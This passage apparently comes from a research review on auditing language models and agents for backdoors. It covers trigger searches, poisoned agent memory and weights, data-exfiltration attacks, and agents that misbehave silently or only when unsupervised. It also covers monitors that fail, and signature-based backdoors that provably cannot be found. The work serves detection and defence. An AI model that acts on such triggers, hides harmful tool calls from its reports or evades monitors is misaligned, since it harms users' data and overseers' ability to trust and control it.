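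Asking for the trigger worked much better. The auditor named the right trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean model. However, Wang and Mannby had supplied the triggered outputs, so the auditor only had to recognise the pattern. The comparison also involved just one model of each kind.

A checker can guard against false evidence by repeating each suspicious conversation with one detail changed. Lamerton and Roger did this by replacing the politician with four others. With everything disclosed, the five prompting techniques drew loyal answers from the 7-billion-parameter model in 18% of cases for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others. The checker can also run the same conversations on a clean reference model.

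### Training the suspect to confess

If prompts cannot produce a reliable confession, a checker with the weights can try further training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, start from a base model M and fine-tune several hundred copies, each with a known behaviour. They then train one small add-on, A, that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. If Δ_i is the change that gives copy i its behaviour, x a general question about unusual habits and y the correct description, the training minimises the average of

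−log p(y | x; M + Δ_i + A).

A second round of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. The checker then attaches A to a suspect fine-tuned from the same base model and asks it the same questions.

An investigator with this adapter identified 59% of the AuditBench behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. That lead may no longer hold, because Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58.0% for batched text continuation after retraining some of the models to correct a data error.

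The adapter also worked on backdoors of a kind it was not trained on. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were encrypted. For seven of them, the method reported the harmful compliance in at least one of five attempts, but it never reported the cipher. Such a report can give a search the target behaviour it needs for scoring, but the search still has to find the trigger.

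The adapter still often reports behaviour that a model doesn't have. On two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of its answers described such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its answers on models without it. The adapter also works less well if the behaviour was already in the base model. For two AuditBench behaviours, this reduced the rate of correct descriptions from 22–26% to 8–10%.

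Kane and colleagues' own method ignores what the model says about itself. Like ICLScan, it relies on a model relearning a behaviour more easily than learning it for the first time, but it changes the weights instead of the prompt. The checker fine-tunes a random fraction p of the parameters on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger, and computes

R = behaviour score after training the fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them.

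A high R at a small p suggests that the behaviour was already there. With 5% of the parameters, the method separated all five backdoored models from their controls. In a comparison among the backdoored models, four of the five responded most readily to examples of their own hidden behaviour.

The useful range of p varied between behaviours. Training too few parameters taught the models nothing, and training too many removed the difference, so a checker has to try several values of p and compare the results with a clean model or with unrelated behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

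### Triggers that never come up

An auditor model can follow up a hint only if the hint appears in one of its conversations. If a trigger turned up by chance in one of every 10,000 conversations that the auditor wrote, an audit as large as Treutlein and colleagues' (2,100 conversations) would have only a 19% chance of including it. If the trigger were an arbitrary string, the chance would be practically zero.

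Testing every possibility in turn takes many audits. Lamerton and Roger suggest pairing each plausible beneficiary with each plausible condition and running perhaps 20 audits per pair. With 100 politicians and 20 conditions, this would take 40,000 audits.

A more systematic search can try more prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), cited by Kane and colleagues, ran a large evolutionary search for prompts that cause open models to behave in unexpected ways. They found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test gave consistent results: with 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so the agreement does not show that such a search can find a trigger that an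 attacker deliberately made rare.

Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming, from March 2026, searches for categories of user requests that lead to bad behaviour. Each category covers many prompts, so the method suits triggers based on a topic but not those that depend on an exact string.

The investigator could also use the suspect's internal activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* outlines a search in which a language model reads the prompts with the most unusual activations and tries to describe what they have in common. Prompts close to the trigger should also have unusual activations, even if the suspect answers them normally, so the search might find clues that are missing from the answers. This idea has not yet been fully studied.

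## What changes when the compromised component is an agent

Most of the methods described so far give a model one input and examine one output. An agent works through a task in many steps, and each step changes what the model reads at the next. A trigger can therefore arrive long after the user's request, and the harm can be an action, such as uploading private files, that the agent never mentions in its answer.

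### The agent loop

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, describe an agent as a loop with three stages. Let q be the user's request, x_t the text the model can see at step t, and s_t the rest of the agent's state, such as an index of its memory. The agent makes a plan p_t, retrieves something m_t from memory, and uses a tool, which returns o_t:

p_t = P(q, x_t, s_t)

m_t = M(q, x_t, s_t, p_t)

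o_t = T(q, x_t, s_t, p_t, m_t).

It then adds all three to the text for the next step:

x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}.

The agent updates its state s_t with the results of its tool calls. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to check an address. The agent looks up the account, and the tool returns the customer's record. If an attacker has put a trigger in that record, the model reads it before choosing its next action, even though the customer's request contained nothing unusual. The trigger then stays in the model's context for the rest of the task.

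Many agents also keep a memory between tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026) writes this as M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where M_t is the memory after task t, τ_t is the trajectory of that task, and U is the agent's procedure for saving information. Before the next task, the agent retrieves the entries that seem relevant. A poisoned tool result from one task can therefore resurface in a later one, and a test that starts every run with an empty memory cannot reproduce this.

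### Poisoned weights and poisoned memories

Feng and colleagues model an attack as tampering with only one of three stages. Someone checking an agent most needs to know whether the tampering is in the language model's weights or in the material around the model.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, put the backdoor in the weights by fine-tuning three open models on agent tasks with half of the training data poisoned. In one attack, the trigger is the phrase "you know" at the end of the user's request. An agent asked to count the files in a directory does so, but if the trigger is present, it first downloads and runs a script from an untrusted source. In two others, the trigger is something the agent encounters during the task, either an invisible button on a web page, which it clicks, or a particular product in an online shop, which it buys. The attacks succeeded at least 85%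 of the time for every model and task, and the agents never took the harmful actions without the trigger.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) poisoned the memory of agents without changing the underlying model. These agents convert each request into an embedding and retrieve the stored examples with the most similar embeddings. The model then imitates those examples. The attacker adds a few examples that contain a trigger and a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. An optimiser chooses the trigger so that all requests containing it have similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary requests. This makes the poisoned examples the closest matches when the trigger appears. With less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned, the agents retrieved a poisoned example for 82% of triggered requests, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%.

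A scan of the weights can find only backdoors in the weights. If an agent's memory were poisoned, the scan would correctly find no backdoor in the model, even though the agent was compromised. The attacker may not need write access to the memory. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, MINJA, that plants malicious records just by interacting with the agent. The tampered chat templates found on Hugging Face in November 2026 were also outside the weights.

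### What happens to the earlier assumptions

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | What becomes of it in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of labels | Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, CSO-LLM | The target is an action. The list of tools may be short, but the arguments can be almost any text. |
| A fixed target text | BAIT, ConfGuard | It holds if the attacker always uses the same command. It fails if the command varies with the task or the harm takes several steps. |
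| A trigger in the user's prompt | GCG, the ToxScreen sweep, ONION | The trigger can be in a web page, a file, a tool result, a memory or the system date. |
| One response per test | Nearly all methods that run the model | The harmful action may come many steps after the trigger, or in a later task. |
| Access to the weights | Trigger inversion, probes, weight comparison | It still helps in checking the model, but reveals nothing about the memory or tools. |
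| A clean reference model | CleanGen, model diffing | A clean model that reads the same poisoned memory may misbehave too. A full comparison needs a whole clean agent. |

The first two assumptions still partly hold. The harness, the software that surrounds the model, accepts only tool calls in a certain format. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors whose target output is a well-formed call, which the harness runs as it would a legitimate one. Because the call has to fit the victim's harness, a checker can restrict the search to valid calls and look for the parts that stay constant, such as a tool's name or the attacker's web address. But the same tool can be harmless with one argument and harmful with another, so the name alone is weak evidence that a call is harmful.

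Losing the third assumption harms a search more. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the presence of a specific file in a directory as an example of a trigger. No wording of the user's request would set off that backdoor, so the search has to vary the agent's surroundings as well. A trigger can also be something the agent infers. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept, AdaptiveBackdoor, in which the agent misbehaves only when it concludes that nobody is supervising it, for instance because the user has switched off confirmation of each command. A tester who leaves confirmation on for safety would see only good behaviour.

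Comparing a suspect with a clean reference is harder for agents than for models because two runs of the same clean agent can diverge after the first step. A search tool may return different results, or the model may choose a different plan. A difference between the suspect and the reference is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the checker repeats both runs many times.

### How well attacks work at each stage

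Feng and colleagues ran seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a simulated car. For GPT models, they report average attack success rates of 77.97% for attacks on memory, 60.28% for attacks on tools and 43.58% for attacks on planning. The success rate is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They write that triggers "persisted" at these rates, but the figures do not measure how many steps a trigger survives.

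The averages also cover a narrow set of cases, since they match the results for only two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on three of the four kinds of agent. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain. The tool figure combines one attack that succeeded 88% of the time with another that succeeded 33%. None of the three averages includes the web agent, where no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time.

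The memory figure also depends on how much of the memory is poisoned. In the version published in July 2026, Feng and colleagues report the same 77.97% when one entry in five is poisoned. The rate was 53% when a tenth of the entries were poisoned and 98% when half were. These shares are far higher than the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues needed with their optimised trigger. Memory attacks were still the most successful kind against the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, while tool attacks did slightly better against DeepSeek models. This is reasonable evidence that memory deserves close attention, but the percentages would probably change with different attacks.

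None of the GPT results involved BadAgent, the attack that retrains the model, so they show what an attacker can do without changing the weights. Measuring the agent's performance would not have exposed the problem. In one test on a coding agent with a Qwen model, the AgentPoison attack succeeded 88% of the time, yet the agent still solved 76% of its tasks, compared with 78% without an attack.

Feng and colleagues also tested a detector that, like CleanGen, uses token probabilities. The tokens of the attacker's target had slightly higher probabilities than other tokens on average, but the difference varied between tasks, and the ROC-AUC was only modestly above 0.5. Feng and colleagues suggest that ordinary reasoning, retrieved text and tool results obscure the signal. For attacks through memory, a simpler explanation may be that CleanGen compares the suspect model with a reference model,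 and if both receive the same poisoned instructions, both may assign the harmful action a high probability. The experiment was preliminary and combined several kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether the method works better on agents with backdoored weights.

### Malice in Agentland

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in the weights of agents that handle shop orders or browse websites. For the shop agent, the trigger is a harmless-looking privacy notice in the customer's record that includes a reference number. When the agent reads the notice, it sends the customer's details to an outside server, then completes the order and reports success.

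With 100 poisoned examples added to about 4,000 clean ones, the agent leaked data in 97% of test tasks. It did so in 1% of tasks with 80 poisoned examples and in none with 40. The web agent needed more poisoned examples, and with 454 among 45,000 the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Further training on up to 5,000 clean examples left the attack's success rate above 90% for the shop agents. Reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks had almost no effect, which makes sense because an agent that leaks the data and still completes the order receives the full reward.

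An attacker can even plant such a backdoor without access to the training data. Developers often train a small agent on trajectories recorded while a larger agent explores websites or uses tools on its own. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions where the larger agent would read them. The larger agent sometimes obeyed, and training on its trajectories taught the smaller agent to do the same. Before this training, the instructions worked on 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks. Afterwards, they worked on 100% and 92%. The attack began outside any model but left a backdoor in the smaller agent's weights, where a scan could in principle find it.

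Boisvert and colleagues then tested four guardrail models, language models trained to flag unsafe content, on the poisoned training data. No guardrail caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples that the attacker supplied directly. The guardrail with the highest detection rate on shop data also flagged 52% of the clean examples, mostly because customer service involves addresses and credit cards. AprielGuard did better on the web examples that came from hidden instructions, catching 69% with no false alarms. But that would have left over 370 poisoned examples in the training data, and in the direct attack 225 were enough for the backdoor to start working.

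The weight-based defence was the monitor from Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights*, which raises an alarm when an input aligns unusually with the main directions of weight change. Boisvert and colleagues count it among the safeguards that failed to detect the attack. It flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless shop-benchmark tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so its alarms were almost useless for telling triggered tasks from harmless ones.

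The monitor learns what is normal from ordinary inputs, and those in this test were a poor match for the agents' tasks. For the shop benchmark, Boisvert and colleagues used 1,000 examples from a mixture that was 93% general tool use, then tested the monitor on airline bookings. They may also have used too few examples. Zhong and Raghunathan's limit on the false alarm rate is about 2t/n for t directions and n inputs. If the monitor watched about 1,100 directions, as in their tests, 1,000 inputs would give a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee at all. The web test used 10,000 inputs, which would lower the limit to about 22%, so the mismatch must explain most of the false alarms there, even though the inputs came from the same simulated websites. Calibrating the monitor on an agent's everyday work might lower the false alarm rate, but this test does not establish whether it would.

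### The cost of a search

At 50 tokens each, the 3.6 million trials of the ToxScreen sweep total 180 million tokens. If each trial were an agent run of 40,000 tokens, the total would be 144 billion, 800 times as many. At the same number of tokens per second, a sweep that took ten hours would take 8,000 hours, or about 11 months. The real increase in time would be somewhat smaller, because models process input tokens faster than they generate output tokens.

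Agent runs use so many tokens because, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, the model receives the whole conversation again at every call. If a run has 20 calls and each adds 190 tokens, the model processes

190 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 39,900 tokens,

although the finished conversation is only 3,800 tokens long. Providers can store the repeated part and charge less for it, but the model still has to take account of every token. For many agents, 40,000 is also a low estimate. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) lists robot-control runs with GPT-6 Astra that used between 89,000 and 1.43 million tokens.

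These figures are for a single pass through a list of candidates. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) estimates that building a trigger one token at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step, takes about 21 passes through the vocabulary for a two-token trigger and 51 for a three-token one. At 144 billion tokens per pass, 51 passes would use over 7 trillion tokens.

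A checker can avoid much of this computation by recording one ordinary run, inserting each candidate into its last tool result, and having the model generate only its next action. In the 20-call example, each trial would use about 3,800 tokens, and the sweep would use 14 billion. This shortcut finds a backdoor only if the model acts on the trigger in that next action. The checker also has to guess where the trigger would appear, because repeating the sweep for web pages, files and memories would multiply the token use again.

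### Scanning the agent's model on its own

When the checker can get the agent's model, the methods for language models still apply. BAIT has detected a BadAgent model, Microsoft's scanner can look for memorised examples, and a comparison with the base model works as before. These methods don't require running the agent, so the checker avoids generating long trajectories. The checker should still write the prompts in the format of the agent's harness and include its tool descriptions, because a backdoor trained to produce a certain tool call may not activate in a plain chat.

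*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such checks on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Once the system date reaches 2026, these models add a second command to the one the user asked for, and it uploads the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at normal settings none of their replies mentioned the upload. The researchers never rewarded this silence, but they inserted the upload into ordinary training conversations without changing the replies, so the models learned to upload the credentials without reporting it. An investigator that reads only an agent's replies would miss this backdoor even after triggering it.

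One check needs no trigger and takes far less work than searching for one. Pallakonda and colleagues gave the models ordinary requests dated before 2026 and raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models produced the upload command on 2–4% of requests. Models trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half never produced it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 200 requests would have a 98% chance of producing the command at least once.

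But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the command because they had planted it, and they did not test the method on other commands. Someone who didn't know the command would need another way to identify a suspicious call. The researchers also poisoned half of their training examples. An attacker who poisoned a smaller share might produce a model that leaks less often, although none of the 161 models in a separate experiment learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

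The other check measures how far the weights have moved from the base model. The backdoored models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as models trained on the clean half of the data. This comparison requires training a clean model with the same recipe, which a large model repository might be able to do. The publisher can misstate the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how large an error the check tolerates.

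A clean result from any of these methods applies only to the model, so the checker still has to examine the memory, the tool descriptions, the chat template and any configuration files the agent reads. A memory check also goes out of date quickly. The weights stay the same until someone retrains or replaces the model, but the agent can save a poisoned tool result to its memory during the first task after the check.

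## Detecting a backdoor from an agent's plans and actions

A backdoor in an agent's model, memory or tools can cause harm only by changing what the agent does. Detectors built for agents therefore analyse the trajectory of plans and actions, and many do not need the model's weights. Feng and colleagues called for defences of this kind after token probabilities proved a weak signal in agents. These detectors can protect a system in use or score the runs that a search produces. But they cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the runs they analyse, so a negative result does not show that the agent is clean.

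### Comparing the request, the plan and the action

ReAgent, the detector in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, looks for contradictions between what the user asked for, what the agent planned and what it did. Write I for the user's instruction, and T_i and A_i for the agent's written thought and its action at step i. ReAgent makes two checks:

1. After each step, it asks whether A_i matches T_i.
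2. When the agent has finished, it reconstructs an instruction I′ from the thoughts T_1, …, T_n alone, and asks whether I′ matches I.

The agent's own language model makes both judgements, guided by a few worked examples. If an attacker corrupts only the action, it no longer matches the thought. Corrupting the thought as well tends to change the reconstructed instruction.

One test agent had a backdoor that made it buy Adidas shoes whenever a request contained "sneaker". A user asked it for men's Stan Smith sneakers with rubber soles, in size 5.5 and under $200. The agent wrote that it should search for Adidas Stan Smith sneakers, ran the search, opened a product page, chose the size and clicked "Buy Now", stating each click in its thoughts. The step-by-step check found nothing wrong. But the reconstructed instruction specified an Adidas shoe, and ReAgent flagged "Adidas" because the user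 had not named a brand. The alarm was correct, but partly by luck, because Stan Smith is an Adidas model and a clean agent might well have made the same search and set off the same alarm.

The researchers tested agents that manage files, edit databases or shop, each built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows the share of attacks that got through, followed by the false positive rate, averaged over the three models:

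| Task and what the attacker corrupted | ReAgent | SelfCheckGPT | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, thought and action | 27% / 4% | 61% / 24% | 51% / 0% |
| Files, action only | 38% / 5% | 81% / 21% | 85% / 0% |
| Database, thought and action | 7% / 7% | 92% / 25% | 98% / 0% |
| Database, action only | 16% / 8% | 91% / 9% | 98% / 0% |
| Shopping, thought and action | 22% / 19% | 90% / 19% | 91% / 0% |
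| Shopping, action only | 26% / 17% | 86% / 21% | 93% / 0% |

Two of the baselines compared with ReAgent don't suit this task. SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers to the same question, was designed to catch invented facts. Rephrasing rewords the request to remove the trigger, but the triggers here were words such as "update" and "sneaker", which carry the user's meaning and so may survive rewording. Pruning the network, a third baseline, let through at least 69% of attacks. These results show that ReAgent can detect backdoors, but not how it would compare with a strong baseline.

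Its false alarms often come from trivial differences, such as "within my price range" in the reconstruction where the user said "below $40". In one comparison, having the model explain its verdicts cut the false positive rate from 38% to 6%.

ReAgent has the most trouble detecting a harmful action that fits the instruction. If a user asks for sneakers without naming a brand and the agent always picks Adidas, the purchase matches the request, and the ReAgent paper acknowledges that the method struggles to detect the bias. An attack could also evade ReAgent by corrupting both the plan and the action, if the plan sounds innocent. An agent that described stealing a file as a routine backup would pass the step-by-step check, and the reconstructed instruction might look like the user's request with some housekeeping added.

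Letting the suspect model judge itself is also risky, because it may read the trigger again while judging. An attacker could train it to approve its own harmful steps, but the researchers did not test this.

### Judging each tool call from outside

Pallakonda and colleagues ran a similar check using models that the attacker had not supplied. A classifier with 66 million parameters rates how dangerous each tool call looks. If it rates a call as critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On the conversations used to train their backdoored agents, this two-stage monitor caught every credential upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. The monitor reads the calls themselves, so it would not help the attacker if the agent didn't mention an upload.

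All the malicious calls contained the same command, so the perfect detection rate covers only one kind of harm. False alarms also add up as an agent makes more calls. If errors were independent, a run with 20 legitimate calls would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm.

General safety monitors did much worse on backdoored tool calls in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026). Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses, but none of the 13 was a backdoored call. Claude Haiku, prompted as an auditor, flagged 22 cases, only one of them correctly. The backdoored calls looked like ordinary tool use and contained little toxic or dangerous content for a monitor to detect. A monitor that checks whether the user's request justifies each call has a better chance of catching them, but it has the same difficulty as ReAgent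 with the Adidas purchase.

### Agents that check each other's reasoning

In *PeerGuard*, Fan and Li (2025) had two agents answer the same multiple-choice question with written reasoning. Each agent then checked whether the other's reasoning supported its answer. The backdoor made an agent choose option C whenever the question contained "cf". When asked what force keeps the planets in orbit, a backdoored agent went through the options, concluded that gravity was the best answer, and then chose C, "electrical". The other agent pointed out the contradiction, even though it had the same backdoor and had made the same mistake.

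When both agents were backdoored, PeerGuard caught between 77% and 97% of triggered answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. It wrongly flagged at most 8.4% of answers to clean questions. When the agents were only told to think step by step, instead of being given the detailed reasoning template, PeerGuard caught between 40% and 77% of triggered answers.

PeerGuard relies on the backdoor changing the answer but not the reasoning. Fan and Li planted the backdoor with hidden instructions in the prompt, which linked the trigger "cf" directly to answer C. A model trained on poisoned examples with false but coherent reasoning would show no contradiction between its reasoning and its answer, so the answer would look like an ordinary mistake. PeerGuard would also miss a harmful tool call made alongside a correct, well-argued answer. Fan and Li did not test it on tasks with tools.

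### Learning from recorded runs

Trace-based classifiers turn each recorded run into a list of numbers and learn which combinations distinguish compromised runs from clean ones. They do not need a description of what the agent should have done. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) used 51 such numbers, including the time per step, the number of files read, the variety of tools and the size of their outputs.

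Sanna collected 1,198 runs from agents built on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half of the runs were compromised, either by malicious examples in the agent's context or by altered tools. Sanna then trained a classifier on each model's runs and tested it on all six models:

| Training data | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
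| One model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| All six models | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| All six, with the model's name as an extra input | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The single-model classifiers were useless on other models, since guessing would give 50% with equal numbers of clean and compromised runs. Sanna attributes this mainly to timing, which varied widely between models. But each model ran on its provider's own hardware, so the classifiers may have learned differences in hardware speed as well as in model behaviour. Training on runs from every model nearly closed the gap, and including the model's name added less than one point. Such training needs labelled compromised runs from each model, which someone checking an unfamiliar agent will not have.

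Even the 92.7% may be too high, because Sanna kept a compromised run only if at least two of its features differed noticeably from the clean average, which excluded the stealthiest runs. The Llama classifier's score of 100% is also suspiciously high, since the best single feature separated the two groups by only a third of a standard deviation. If all 51 features separated the groups that well and were independent and normally distributed, combining them would give about 88%. The classifier may have used a more complicated pattern, or a side effect of how Sanna produced the runs.

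The study includes no backdoors in model weights. It also shows what 90% accuracy would mean in practice. If 100 of 10,000 daily runs were compromised, the classifier would catch 93 of them and raise about 703 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real.

*AgentShield* (2026) reports better transfer. It sets traps for compromised agents and uses the resulting alarms to label runs. A classifier trained on those labels worked on unseen models and languages. The attacks came from malicious prompts, so this result does not show whether a classifier trained on traces from a model with a backdoor in its weights would also transfer.

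A change of tools can cause the same failure as a change of model. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which four altered tools each add an encrypted piece of a program to their results. After the run, a component outside the agents assembles the pieces and executes the program. A classifier that monitored each run in progress flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, typically with 12 steps left. It also flagged about 1% of runs that contained no pieces. AgentDoG, a monitor trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, flagged 92% of all runs, safe or not.

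The successful classifier had mostly learned that encrypted text is long and looks random. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues re-encoded the pieces as English words and withheld the length of the text, the classifier caught only 44% of attacks at a similar false positive rate. A version trained on one set of tools and tested on another had an F1 score of zero but a ROC-AUC of 0.86. It ranked the runs fairly well, but its threshold was wrong for the new tools, which a checker might correct with clean runs from those tools. Sanna's cross-model results are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so the underlying ranking could be similarly good.

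Fernandez Arias and colleagues warn that a backdoor in the weights may leave no such statistical trace. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) found that even monitors with the full record of a run missed distributed attacks unless they could decode the pieces.

### Finding the compromised component

When a run looks wrong, the checker has to find which part of the agent caused it. Reading the transcript is a poor way to do this, because the step that carries out a harmful action is often not the step that led to it. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that language models correctly named the decisive step in a failed run only about 14% of the time. Shah's tool instead reruns the agent with one thing changed, such as an action, a tool result, the earlier history or the model, and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs.

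Suppose that a shop's agent has emailed a customer's details to an unknown address. It consists of a language model, a memory, a tool that looks up customer records and a tool that sends email. The checker has a trusted version of each part and repeats the task 20 times per set-up, with no real emails leaving the test system. These invented results show how the comparison works:

| Part replaced by a trusted one | Runs in which the agent tries to send the details |
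|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 |
| Model | 0 of 20 |
| Memory | 17 of 20 |
| Record tool | 0 of 20 |
| Email tool | 18 of 20 |

The memory and the email tool make no clear difference, since 17 and 18 are well within chance variation. Replacing either the model or the record tool stops the leak, so the checker next puts the suspect parts into an otherwise trusted agent. If the suspect record tool causes the leak there, its results probably contain instructions that a clean model will follow. If neither part causes the leak alone but the two together cause it in 18 of 20 runs, the record probably contains the trigger for a backdoor in the model. The trusted model should be the suspect's own base model if possible, because an unrelated model might just be better at ignoring malicious instructions.

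Testing one part at a time would attribute the whole effect, 0.9, to the model and again to the record tool. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit, avoids this double counting. It is calculated by adding the suspect parts to a trusted agent in every possible order and averaging how much each part raises the rate of harm. Here, whichever of the two is added second raises the rate by 0.9, and each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.45. Shah tested the same calculation on a simulated run in which two steps caused a failure only in combination, and got 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third.

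Testing all 16 combinations of the four parts 20 times each takes 320 runs. At 40,000 tokens per run, that is 12.8 million tokens, far fewer than a search for the trigger would need. But 20 runs give only a rough estimate, and a combination with no harmful runs in 20 could still cause harmful behavior in up to about 16% of runs.

Some defences make a similar comparison while the agent is working. *DriftNet* (2026) describes one, MELON, which checks whether the agent would take the same next action without the user's task. If it would, the action probably came from something in the tool results. MELON would miss a weight backdoor whose trigger is in the user's request, because removing the request also removes the trigger.

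Replacement tests are valid only if the rerun reproduces the original conditions. The checker has to start from a copy of the memory made before the run and, if the trigger is a date, set the system clock back. Replacing the memory may stop the harm without revealing which tool wrote the poisoned entry in an earlier task.

The row with nothing replaced is a control for changes caused by the replay itself. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control, repeating the agent's original action through the same replay process as the altered one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found such changes in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, where they restored identical snapshots of 24 test states in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but at a tool failure rate of 20% they differed from the original run in 20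 of the 24 states. The snapshots had not recorded the position of the random number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final results had matched even before this fix, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem.

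## Backdoors that provably cannot be found, and flaws that look like backdoors

Better detectors will miss fewer backdoors, but no efficient detector can find them all if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) by showing how a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no such detector can find. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

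In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

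To plant the backdoor, the firm adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message m and another part as a possible signature z:

```
if z is a valid signature of m: give the attacker's answer
otherwise: give the original classifier's answer
```

In the black-box result, a bank that can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored classifier and the original. The result holds for any classifier, however the firm trained it, and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

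A search-based detector cannot tell whether it is getting closer to a trigger, because an almost valid signature fails in the same way as a random one. The weights do not help it find a trigger either, since they contain only the public key. They might reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so someone inspecting a large model might not recognise one.

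### Hiding the backdoor from someone with the weights

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))).

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the output weights w_i. A dishonest trainer draws the g_i so that each one's inner product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the classification.

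Telling these vectors from honestly chosen ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Even a checker with the weights and the training data cannot do it efficiently. The trainer can run the prescribed program on the prescribed data and cheat only in choosing the random numbers. A client who supplied those numbers and verified the training would prevent the attack. A second version, for networks with the more common ReLU activation function, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

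*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained models do not have. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key's owner can find, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

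Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and gives its owner an advantage. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The secret is a vector z that an attacker could add to any input, changing the input a great deal while barely changing the output.

If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. The tester could find a vector like z by trying every possibility, but honestly trained networks have such vectors too, so finding one would not prove that anyone had planted it.

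### Whether the cryptography still holds

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, but none undermines these theorems. In July, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK attack still takes exponential time and does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. Even if HAWK were broken, someone planting a signature backdoor could use a different scheme.

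Anthropic released four more papers on lattices on 30 November. One describes a quantum attack on two encryption standards, but the attack would need more than 2^1000 operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The other three support the security of lattice-based systems. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack for conventional computers, and no quantum improvement against lattices with less structure than those in the standards. The white-box theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, so these results do not weaken its assumption. The black-box theorem requires only one-way functions, which the results do not affect.

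### A game between attacker and defender

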